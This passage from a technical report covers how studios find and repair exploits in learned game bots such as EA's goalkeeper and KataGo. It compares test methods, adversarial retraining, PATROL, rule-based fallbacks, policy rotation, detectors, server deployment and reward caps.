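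The learned goalkeeper passed 91.5% of the tests in the suite, while the hand-coded one passed 94%. Sestini and colleagues point out that experts originally wrote the suite for the hand-coded goalkeeper, which gives that goalkeeper an advantage. The learned goalkeeper saved more shots in a separate test, so its slightly lower pass rate doesn't mean it is the worse goalkeeper.

Many of these tests check a movement instead of a result, which Pang and colleagues would consider too strict. Checking movement makes sense for EA, because its designers also care whether a goalkeeper looks human. But a goalkeeper can move towards the correct post and still arrive too late. A test for a known exploit should also measure how often the attack scores, and should vary the starting position a little. Otherwise a repair could pass the test while the same trick still works from half a metre away.

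### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what each method needs and what it is likely to find.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | Playable build, exact positions and a reward for scoring | 48 hours on one PC for 30 attackers | Different repeatable ways to score |
| MADRID | Control of starting positions, plus other policies for comparison | Eight short episodes for each situation tried | Situations where weaker policies do better |
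| Plain fuzzing | Control of the starting situation, total reward and a definition of failure | 5,000 tests per task in the replication study | Many failures, often of similar kinds |
| Random testing | Control of the starting situation and a definition of failure | Same number of tests as fuzzing | Fewer failures, sometimes more varied |
| Human testers | Playable build | Hours of skilled work, repeated after changes | Tricks that people can perform, and behaviour that looks wrong |
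| Scenario suite | Control of the situation and a record of the bot's movements | Expert time to write each test, then little to rerun | Known faults that have come back |

None of the automated methods needs access to the bot's neural network, so they also work on hand-coded bots and on bots that combine hand-coded and learned parts. However, most need more control over the game than a customer has, because customers usually can't place the players and the ball wherever they want.

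A small studio could run its scenario suite and some random tests every night, since both are automatic. RAID's 48-hour run would fit into a weekend. On Monday, a playtester could watch the 20 or so strategies, discard the intended ones and try to perform the rest. The studio would then add each confirmed exploit to the suite as a scenario, recording the attacker's approach and shot as the starting point for a repair.

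## Repairing a bot by retraining

Once a studio has confirmed an exploit, the obvious repair is to train the bot against it. In adversarial retraining, the developer freezes the adversarial policy, unfreezes the bot and trains the bot until it wins. This reverses the roles in the original attack, so a studio that can train an adversarial policy already has the tools for it.

### Retraining against one attacker

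Xing and colleagues reported in their Black Hat talk that they had retrained the victim bots in all five games they had attacked. In You Shall Not Pass, the retrained runner ignored the blocker on the floor and ran straight to the finish line. In Sumo Humans, where the attacker had been luring its victim over the edge of the ring, the retrained victim stayed where it was and the match ended in a draw.

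Retraining also ended in draws in StarCraft II and Sumo Ants. The Sumo Ants result is no improvement, because the attacker was already forcing draws by jumping out of the ring, which the victim can't prevent. Retraining failed completely in Kick and Defend, where the kicker played even worse than before and fell over.

Xing and colleagues blame the design of Kick and Defend, which they say makes it hard for the kicker to win. That explanation is doubtful, since kickers won about 71% of their matches against a normal goalkeeper in later tests by Bui and colleagues. The retraining may have gone wrong instead.

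A studio needs a retrained bot to withstand new attacks as well as the old one, because players will look for new tricks. Gleave and colleagues therefore retrained their victims and then attacked them again. They retrained some against the adversarial policy alone and others against a mixture of that policy and a normal opponent, so that training still rewarded ordinary skills. Retraining protected a victim against the attacker it had trained with, but repeating the attack method produced a new adversarial policy that beat it.

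The new attacker instead won by physically getting in the victim's way. Gleave and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining might therefore protect against a range of attackers. Forcing attackers to block their opponents would already be progress for a studio, because blocking is at least how the designers intended the game to be played.

The 2021 attack paper by Guo and colleagues also reports that retraining made victims more resistant. In *PATROL* (2023), Guo and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as evidence that retraining works only against the attacker used for it. Both can be true, so a studio has to train a new exploiter against every repaired bot before calling the repair a success.

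### Why repair and attack can cycle

If one round of retraining leaves a new weakness, further rounds of attack and repair may never reach a point where no attack works. *PATROL* shows this with a very simple game, matching pennies.

Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. The victim wins a point if the coins match, and the attacker wins a point if they differ. If the victim plays heads with probability p and the attacker plays heads with probability q, the victim's average score is

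V = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose the victim starts by playing heads 40% of the time. The best attack is to play heads every time, and the victim then loses an average of 0.2 points a round. Retraining against this attacker teaches the victim to always play heads too, so it wins every round. The next attacker plays tails, so the victim learns to play tails, and so on.

| Version of the victim | Plays heads | Best attack | Victim's score against that attack |
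|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Always heads | −0.2 |
| First repair | 100% | Always tails | −1 |
| Second repair | 0% | Always heads | −1 |
| Third repair | 100% | Always tails | −1 |

The third repair is identical to the first, so the process will repeat forever. Each repaired version beats the attacker it was meant to beat, but all of them are more exploitable than the original, with an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, compared with 0.2.

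The cycle continues because each repair trains the victim against only the latest attacker. A victim facing both attackers would score 2p − 1 against the one that plays heads and 1 − 2p against the one that plays tails. The worse of these two scores is highest when p is 0.5, which is the equilibrium. This is one reason AlphaStar's league kept frozen copies of its old exploiters.

Guo and colleagues also alternated attack and repair for ten rounds in You Shall Not Pass, Pong, StarCraft II and a small mathematical game. The policies did not settle on one way of playing in any of the four games, but ten rounds is not many, and a bot can become harder to beat without settling.

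### How EA repairs its goalkeeper

EA's method for its football goalkeeper is the best-documented repair process for a learned bot in a commercial game. It starts when a tester or a professional goalkeeper finds a situation that the learned goalkeeper handles badly, such as an exploit. Sestini and colleagues then take four steps:

1. Build a training scenario from that one situation.
2. Create new policy and action-value networks with random starting numbers.
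3. Train them in the new scenario only, but take half of every training batch from stored recordings of earlier training.
4. Add the new play to the store, then move on to the next problem.

EA's researchers call this retraining fine-tuning, although they discard the old network's weights and train a new network. The new network relearns the old skills from the recordings while it learns the new one from fresh play. Starting again avoids loss of plasticity, a known problem in which networks that have trained for a long time become worse at learning anything new. EA's main training resets its networks every 100,000 steps for the same reason.

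The method relies on Soft Actor-Critic's ability to reuse stored gameplay. A studio that used PPO, as Tencent did for Shūkai, would probably have to run the old scenarios again.

Taking exactly half of each batch from new play also matters. When the researchers instead added the new play to the old store and sampled from everything at random, the goalkeeper learned more slowly and was still worse at the end, probably because the new scenario rarely came up. If the store already held all 600,000 steps of the main training, the 200,000 steps of a repair would make up only a quarter of it even at the end.

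The goalkeeper paper gives 3 to 6 hours for each repair. Sestini and colleagues (2026) give 2 to 4 hours, depending on the exploit's complexity, which is within their limit of about 4 hours for correcting a released game. Testing the new network and getting an update to players would take additional time.

#### What each repair changed

The researchers repaired the goalkeeper's failures in three situations, one after another. After each repair, they tested it on all three situations and on the scenarios from the last phase of its main training, with 500 attempts at each. The table gives the success rates.

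| Test | Before repair | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last phase of main training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Situation 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Situation 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Situation 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Average | 33.0% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

The first repair worked very well on situation 1, but it cut the goalkeeper's success rate in situation 2 from 13.8% to 0.1%. A developer would have missed this drop by looking only at the repaired situation, the main training scenarios or the average, which rose by eight points.

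This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills when it trains on something new. Training adjusts the same roughly 300,000 numbers for every situation, so a change that helps in one can cause harm in another. The stored recordings protect the skills they contain, and they came from the main training, which explains why the top row hardly changed. But the first repair included no practice on situation 2.

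A single network can handle both situations if it is trained on both. After the second repair, the goalkeeper succeeded in 70.4% of attempts at situation 1 and 60.4% at situation 2, so the two situations don't simply need opposite behaviour.

The third repair gained 14 points in situation 3, which is close to the best the researchers expect there, but lost 11 points in situation 2. The average rose by only 0.4 points. Sestini and colleagues (2026) therefore say that the strategy has diminishing returns and that repeated repairs increase the risk of forgetting.

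Some of this may come from how the recordings accumulate. Suppose the store keeps every recording and the software samples them evenly. Play from situation 1 would then make up half of each batch during its own repair, 12.5% during the second repair and 10% during the third. By the tenth, it would fall to about 4%. A studio could counter this by reserving a fixed share of each batch for every past exploit, or by repairing several exploits in one run.

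Splitting the bot into smaller policies, as Sestini and colleagues propose, would also limit forgetting. Developers could retrain a separate policy for crosses, for example, without affecting how the goalkeeper handles a striker running straight at it. But players could then look for weaknesses in the switch between policies.

#### Checking a repair

The table is a good reason to rerun every old test after every repair, including tests for situations the repair wasn't meant to affect. A studio should also check each result separately. For example, it could reject any repair that lowers the success rate in a known situation by more than five points, unless a designer accepts the trade-off. Under that rule, all three of EA's repairs would have needed a designer's approval.

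The top row is also a weaker check than it seems, because it measures the goalkeeper in scenarios it trained on and whose recordings it keeps replaying. The independent test of 2,000 shots that EA used to compare the learned goalkeeper with the hand-coded one would better measure its general ability, but the table omits that test.

The experiment also did not test the repaired goalkeeper against a striker newly trained to beat it, which might still find another way to score. The results show that EA can correct the goalkeeper's play in a known situation within a working day. Even in situation 1, however, the final goalkeeper failed in 31% of attempts, which may be often enough for players to keep using the trick.

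### Three defences for KataGo

Researchers have done far more to repair KataGo, the Go program that loses to looped groups, than to repair any video-game bot with published results. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because KataGo is extremely strong and players have a limited set of legal moves.

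#### Practising hand-built positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions that resembled the looped-group attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more versions of the attack. KataGo learned to beat the original attacker every time.

Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, with only a slight change in its strategy.

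Another attacker found a trick that needs no loop, which is to get KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo's position collapses. Giving up the stones makes no sense, since KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, and the sacrifice wouldn't have helped even without the rule.

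In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack and from a newer looped attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker, which built a larger and longer loop and beat the May 2024 version.

#### Nine rounds of attack and repair

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round of retraining, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

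With enough search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, so the process did not cycle as matching pennies does. KataGo probably kept this ability because its training data still included games from every previous round. But each new attacker generally found another variation of the loop, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo seems to have learned the particular loops it saw without learning what they had in common.

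The researchers also trained a separate attacker against the final version, starting from an early attacker that had never played against any of the repaired versions. This new attacker also learned a looped-group attack.

#### How the defences held up

Besides the two kinds of retraining, the table lists a third defence, which replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. More visits mean the defended program searched more positions before each move.

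| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Looped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
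| Nine rounds of retraining | Separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining did make KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97% of its games against the undefended program, while the separate attacker won only 4% against the retrained one. However, training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the final attacker in the series, which used 26%, still won often when KataGo searched much further.

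The vision transformer took longer to train than a convolutional network and played worse with the same amount of search. Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

The retrained versions of KataGo remained vulnerable when they used very little search, which is the most worrying result for video games. A learned goalkeeper or fighter has no time to search, so retraining may help it less than it helped KataGo.

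A slightly more encouraging result is that, over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as repairing KataGo. After a game is released, its players do much of the searching for exploits for free, so the studio pays mainly for repairs. But players can use each exploit until the studio repairs the bot. Some will also be able to copy new attacks, as a human expert did with several of those against the defended Go programs.

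Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find more efficient ways to generate them. They also suggest methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium, such as PSRO and DeepNash, a system that learned the board game Stratego.

### PATROL: training towards an equilibrium

PATROL, the method that Guo and colleagues presented in 2023, also aims for an equilibrium. Instead of repairing one exploit after another, it tries to train a policy whose worst result is as good as possible. It keeps a small pool of policies for each side of a two-player game and repeats three steps:

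1. For each policy, find the opponent in the pool that does best against it.
2. Train the policy against that opponent with PPO.
3. Update a network that estimates the players' average scores.

At the end, every policy plays every opponent, and the developer keeps the strongest one for each side.

The method tries to shrink a gap between two scores:

gap = V(best reply to π₂, π₂) − V(π₁, best reply to π₁)

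V is the first player's average score. The first term is the score that player could get by replying perfectly to π₂, and the second is the score it gets when its opponent replies perfectly to π₁. In matching pennies, if the first player chooses heads 40% of the time and the second always chooses heads, the gap is 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2. If both choose heads half the time, both terms are 0, so the gap is 0. In the researchers' tests, PATROL found this solution, while self-play and fictitious play didn't converge.

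#### How far the guarantee reaches

Guo and colleagues prove that the final pair of policies, marked with stars, satisfies

V(π₁, π₂\*) − ε ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ V(π₁\*, π₂) + ε

for every possible π₁ and π₂. This is the equilibrium inequality with some slack, ε, on each side. An opponent could push the first player's average score at most ε below what it gets against π₂\*.

Here ε is the error in the estimated scores. The number of matches the developer must collect grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many matches.

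The proof assumes a two-player zero-sum game in which both players act at the same time. It also requires that the score change smoothly as the policies change and that the size of each training update stay within certain limits. The researchers say the guarantee doesn't carry over to turn-based games such as Go and poker, and they leave team games to future work.

Two further assumptions are hard to meet in practice. Training must converge, and the pool must be large enough that its best opponent is as good as any possible opponent. The main experiments used only two policies per side. Suppose every first player in such a pool plays heads and every second player plays tails. The gap measured within the pool is 0, even though the first player loses every round and could win every round by switching to tails. PPO would quickly find that switch in such a small game, but it could easily miss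 a good reply in StarCraft II.

One of the paper's own test games illustrates the danger. Two players choose numbers x and y between −50 and 50, and the first player wants to make

f(x, y) = x³ − 9x² − 2x³y²

as low as possible. The paper lists x = 6, y = 0 as the equilibrium and counts it as a success that PATROL settled there. At that point f is −108. But if y stays at 0, the first player can choose x = −50 and bring f down to −147,500. The point is therefore only a local equilibrium, and a bot stuck there is still open to an attacker that plays very differently from its training partners.

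The guarantee also sets a floor on a bot's results, but that floor can be low. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's policies won only 24% of its matches against the other, so even if the pair were a perfect equilibrium, the weaker side would be guaranteed no more than 24%. In a fighting game that treats both sides alike, a perfect equilibrium would guarantee each side an even score.

A studio that stops training after two days doesn't know ε and can't tell whether its pool contained the right opponents. The theorem is a reason to expect that more training will help, but the studio can't use it to promise a win rate for the finished bot.

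#### PATROL in StarCraft II

Guo and colleagues used PATROL to train one StarCraft II policy for each side. The two policies won 76% and 74% of their matches against policies from ordinary self-play, and 98% and 100% against a version of self-play that always practised against its strongest earlier opponent. These win rates measure strength, which can differ a lot from exploitability.

The researchers then attacked PATROL's bots and the self-play bots with the plain PPO attack and with the attack that disrupts the victim's actions. Both attacks won less often against PATROL's bots. Because every attacker had the same training settings, this is fair evidence that PATROL made the bots harder to exploit.

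The PATROL bot's own training partner won about half of its matches against the bot, and on average the attackers also did worse than that. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation of the guarantee, but it could equally mean that the attackers needed more training. An attacker that does worse than the training partner has not found the best response to the bot, because the partner is already a better one. Training the attackers for longer, or starting them from the training partner, would be a harder test.

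PATROL takes moderately longer to train than self-play. Training for You Shall Not Pass took 41.5 hours on one server with four graphics cards, compared with 24 hours for self-play. The method would suit a one-on-one fighting game in which the bots train only on wins and losses, but it fits EA's goalkeeper much less well. A football match involves two whole teams, and the penalty for jerky movement means that the goalkeeper's reward isn't simply the opposite of the striker's, so the guarantee wouldn't apply even after perfect training.

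## Limiting exploitation without retraining

Retraining takes hours at best, and the new network may have weaknesses of its own. A studio can instead keep the policy and change things around it, such as the rules that override it, the computer it runs on or the rewards for beating it. Researchers have tested hand-coded rules and policy rotation against trained attackers. The other measures are supported mostly by arithmetic and by what studios know about ordinary cheating.

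### Hand-coded rules for known situations

A hand-coded fallback takes over from the network in situations that the network plays badly. The best-tested example is a rule that Wang and colleagues added to the Go program KataGo after their first attacker tricked it into passing too early. The rule lets KataGo pass only when all its legal moves lie inside territory that it can't lose. This stopped the trick completely and weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both searched 2,048 positions per move.

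The rule also stopped the crude script that had won almost half its games as White by placing stones around the edge of the board. But attackers can still look for exploits the rule doesn't cover. The second attacker, which trained against the patched version, won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo used no search.

The developer of a football game could write a similar rule. If strikers kept scoring by dribbling along the goal line, the old hand-coded positioning system could take over whenever an opponent had the ball within 2 metres of the line. The developer should first test the exploit against the hand-coded system, which can perform worse than an exploited network.

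*SUB-PLAY* (2024) reports results from a small simulation in which three predators chase two prey. In one setting, learned predators had a catch rate of 0.90 against hand-coded prey but 0.58 against prey trained to exploit them. Hand-coded predators had catch rates of 0.26 against the hand-coded prey and 0.31 against the trained prey. The exploit didn't work on the hand-coded predators, but replacing the learned predators with them would still have cut the catch rate against the trained prey by almost half.

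Switching between the network and the rule can create a new weakness. Sestini and colleagues at EA say that how best to hand over control is an open problem. A striker who dribbles back and forth across the 2-metre mark could make the goalkeeper switch systems repeatedly. Separate thresholds would help, for example switching at 2 metres and switching back at 3.

### Rotating several policies

A studio can also train several policies and pick one at random before each match. If an exploit wins 90% of matches against policy A and 30% against policy B, choosing between them with equal probability lowers the exploit's win rate to 60%. The table adds a second exploit that works better against B.

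| Player's method | Against A | Against B | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit X every time | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Exploit Y every time | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Recognise the policy, then choose | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The studio can do slightly better by using A in 42% of matches and B in 58%, which holds both exploits to 55%. But a player who can tell the policies apart early in the match gets 85% against the even mix, the average of the best exploit against each. Rotation therefore works only if the policies have different weaknesses and the player can't tell them apart early in the match.

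Policies that come from similar training often share weaknesses. In the transfer tests by Guo and colleagues, the best attacker in You Shall Not Pass avoided losing in 89% of matches against the bot it was trained to beat and 60% against a second bot. Choosing between the two bots at random, with equal probability, would therefore have lowered the attacker's rate to about 75%. In StarCraft II, the same calculation gives a drop from 98% to only 95%.

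These calculations assume that the attacker has practised against only one of the policies. In the supplement to their 2021 paper, Guo and colleagues trained the attacker against the rotation itself. In Kick and Defend, the penalty shootout, the victim chose between two well-trained self-play policies with equal probability in each round. The attacker still won 80% of the time, about the same as against a single fixed victim.

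Rotation failed here because a random choice between two frozen policies is itself a fixed strategy, so the attacker can look for one routine that works against both. The test covered one game and two policies, and the researchers call it an initial exploration.

*SUB-PLAY* compares the two kinds of attacker over 30 combinations of team size and visibility. When the attacker could train against every policy in the rotation, its effectiveness changed by less than 0.3% in all 30. When it could train against only a third of them, its effectiveness fell by about 13% on average, but this ranged from a 43% fall to a 10% rise. The paper suggests training the policies to be as different as possible and regularly replacing some of them.

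How often a bot switches policies also matters. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (2021) studies radio users who share channels with an attacker. The users switch between saved policies more often than their central unit retrains them, which the paper argues makes them harder to imitate than retraining alone does. If a studio rotated two goalkeepers weekly, players would have a week to practise against each, and anything they learned would work again when that goalkeeper came back.

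Rotation adds little computation because only one network runs at a time, and the stored copies take up little space. The main burden is on designers, who have to test and approve every policy.

### Detecting abnormal play

A detector could monitor the bot's network during a match and raise an alarm when its activations look unlike those from ordinary play. Gleave and colleagues found that adversarial policies produced the least likely activations of any opponents they tested, and *SUB-PLAY* also reports clear differences. Neither study built a working detector.

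To build a live detector, a studio would record activations from many normal matches and fit a statistical model to them. The software would then use the model to calculate the likelihood of the activations at each step of a new match, and raise an alarm if the average over the last few seconds fell below a threshold. This is harder than the task in the experiment, because Gleave and colleagues collected 20,000 steps of play against each opponent, while a live detector has data from only part of one match.

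#### False alarms

Suppose 1% of players use an exploit, and the detector flags 95% of them along with 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 players, it flags 95 exploiters and 495 honest players, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. Checking more matches per player has limited benefit, because an honest player with an unusual style will trigger the alarm repeatedly. The real false-alarm rate could also be much higher than 5%. In Sumo Humans, the model scored unfamiliar normal opponents as being as abnormal as random play.

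A mild response makes false alarms easier to accept. The blinded runner from You Shall Not Pass, which can't observe its opponent, beats the adversarial blocker 99% of the time but a normal blocker only 22% of the time. Suppose a detector switched to the blinded runner at the start of 90% of adversarial matches and, by mistake, 10% of normal ones. The runner's win rates would be

- against the adversarial blocker: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 14% ≈ 91%
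- against the normal blocker: 0.9 × 53% + 0.1 × 22% ≈ 50%

The bot would lose three points in ordinary play and gain 77 against the attacker. These figures depend on invented detection rates, and a real detector would raise the alarm only after the match had started, perhaps when the runner was already falling over.

Speed is another obstacle. If the model tracks how each pair of the 128 recorded activations varies together, one check takes roughly 20 × 128², or 330,000, multiplications. That is about as much computation as running EA's goalkeeper network, and the time budget is too small to run a second network of that size. A simpler model would be faster, or the studio could check recordings after the match.

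#### How an attacker could adapt

An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in training:

maximise E[ match result − β · alarm score ]

Here β sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. The attacker may have to accept a less effective exploit, but its behaviour no longer has to look strange. If the detector runs on the player's machine, the attacker may be able to read the detector's score directly. Otherwise, the attacker can tell from a sudden change in the bot's behaviour that the detector has raised an alarm. A human player can play normally and save the exploit for a decisive moment.

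A detector trained to recognise one attack could miss another. Guo and colleagues compared the activations that two different attacks caused in the same StarCraft II bot and found them substantially different. A detector triggered by a sharp drop in the bot's estimated chance of winning would be too late against the looped-group attack in Go, where that estimate often stays high until one move before the capture.

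Most earlier detectors look for altered observations. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) uses a network to predict the next screen image in five Atari games, since a tampered image tends not to fit the sequence. The method also suggests a replacement action. An opponent who lies down on the pitch produces a consistent sequence of images, so this check would not detect the attack. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise argues that existing detection methods work only against attacks that manipulate the environment. In its experiments, CAMP, a defence of that kind, had no effect on adversarial policies.

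### Server or player's device

Running the network on the player's device gives the player a copy of the network. *Cheating at Online Video Games*, a post by the security company Bishop Fox, uses StarCraft II to explain the general problem. Each player's computer holds the full state of the map, including the parts that the game hides, and cheat programs find and display this information. The studio can disguise the data or scan for known cheat programs, but Bishop Fox argues that no storage method can hide data from a player whose computer can read it.

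The same reasoning applies to a policy network, which the device has to read whenever the bot acts. Copying the network is harder on a locked-down console than on a PC. If the game stores the network in a common file format, an attacker can run the extracted copy with ordinary tools. Sestini and colleagues mention one such format, ONNX, as an option for deployment.

An attacker who can play the game offline can train against the bot without extracting its network. EA's goalkeeper makes 12 decisions a second at normal speed, so training for 20 million steps, as Gleave and colleagues did for their attacks, would take 19 days of continuous play. Ten machines could do it in two days without the studio knowing.

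If the bot runs on a server, the studio can limit how much each account plays against it. With a limit of four hours a day, the same 20 million steps would take one account almost four months. An attacker with ten accounts would need about 12 days, but ten accounts that play the same bot for four hours every day are fairly easy to notice. The studio can also replace the network for everyone without waiting for players to install an update.

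A central server doesn't prevent cheating if it sends players information they should not have. According to Bishop Fox, StarCraft II's server does this, so cheats still work. To protect a bot, the server has to run the bot's neural network itself and send players only the bot's visible actions.

This costs money and adds delay. A round trip of 50 milliseconds is three frames at 60 frames per second, which could matter to a goalkeeper. Many single-player games also have to work offline.

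Secrecy also gives only limited protection. Wang and colleagues developed their attack on a freely available copy of KataGo, and one of them then used it by hand against a version that someone else ran on a public server. A studio that uses the same network offline and in ranked matches gives attackers a copy of the ranked bot to practice on, so training a separate network for ranked play would be safer.

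### Monitoring live matches

In *PATROL*, Guo and colleagues assume that a developer will update a bot after observing a large number of losses. The overall win rate is a poor way to notice them. Suppose players normally win 40% of matches against a bot, and 1% of players learn an exploit that wins 95%. If everyone plays equally often, the new average is

0.99 × 40% + 0.01 × 95% = 40.55%

A popular game can collect enough matches to measure a rise this small, since about 30,000 matches reduce the margin of error to 0.55 points. But a holiday, a new character or an influx of beginners could easily move the average by more than that.

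Individual players' records are much more revealing. A player with a true win rate of 40% against the bot has about a one in three million chance of winning at least 19 of 20 matches. A very strong player who normally wins 80% has a 7% chance, so the studio should also compare each player's results against the bot with their results against people. Someone who wins 95% of matches against the bot and 45% against humans of similar rank has probably found a weakness in the bot.

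The studio can then look for repeated patterns. In a football game, it could group goals by shot type and position, as EA's RAID testing tool does for hockey. If shots from one spot go in 90% of the time, it will stand out even when few players use it. Staff can watch those goals and add a test for each exploit they confirm. A rapid rise in the number of players using the same pattern would suggest that a video of it is spreading, which makes a repair more urgent.

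Monitoring requires the studio to receive match data, so it misses anyone who plays offline. It also finds an exploit only after players have started using it.

### Reward caps and player reports

Capping the rewards for beating bots limits the damage while an exploit still works. Suppose each win earns 100 coins. A player who wins 4 of 10 matches a day earns 400 coins, while one who uses an exploit to win 57 of 60 earns 5,700. A daily cap of 1,000 coins doesn't affect the first player and cuts the second player's earnings by 82%.

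If bots are disguised as human players, stopping the coins only after wins against bots lets players work out which opponents were bots and use the exploit on them. A cap on all rewards from that game mode would avoid the problem, but it would also affect people who play a lot against humans.

The rank players can gain by exploiting a bot is harder to cap than the coins they can earn. Tencent chose to use its Shūkai bot only in the lower half of Naruto Mobile's ladder. Whatever the reason, this limits how far an exploit can raise a player's rank. The tests of rules and rotation measured win rates, not earnings, so they provide no evidence on how well caps discourage players from looking for exploits.

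Players can also report exploits to the studio, which matters most for offline games that send back no data. A useful report includes a recording and the game version, and ideally enough information to recreate the situation. The studio could offer a small reward to the first person who reports each exploit, since a player who benefits from one otherwise has good reason to keep quiet.

In the closest documented example, from Go, Wang and colleagues gave their attacker's game records to KataGo's developer for use in training. They were researchers who wanted to publish the weakness, so their cooperation gives little evidence of how many ordinary players would report an exploit that was winning them matches.
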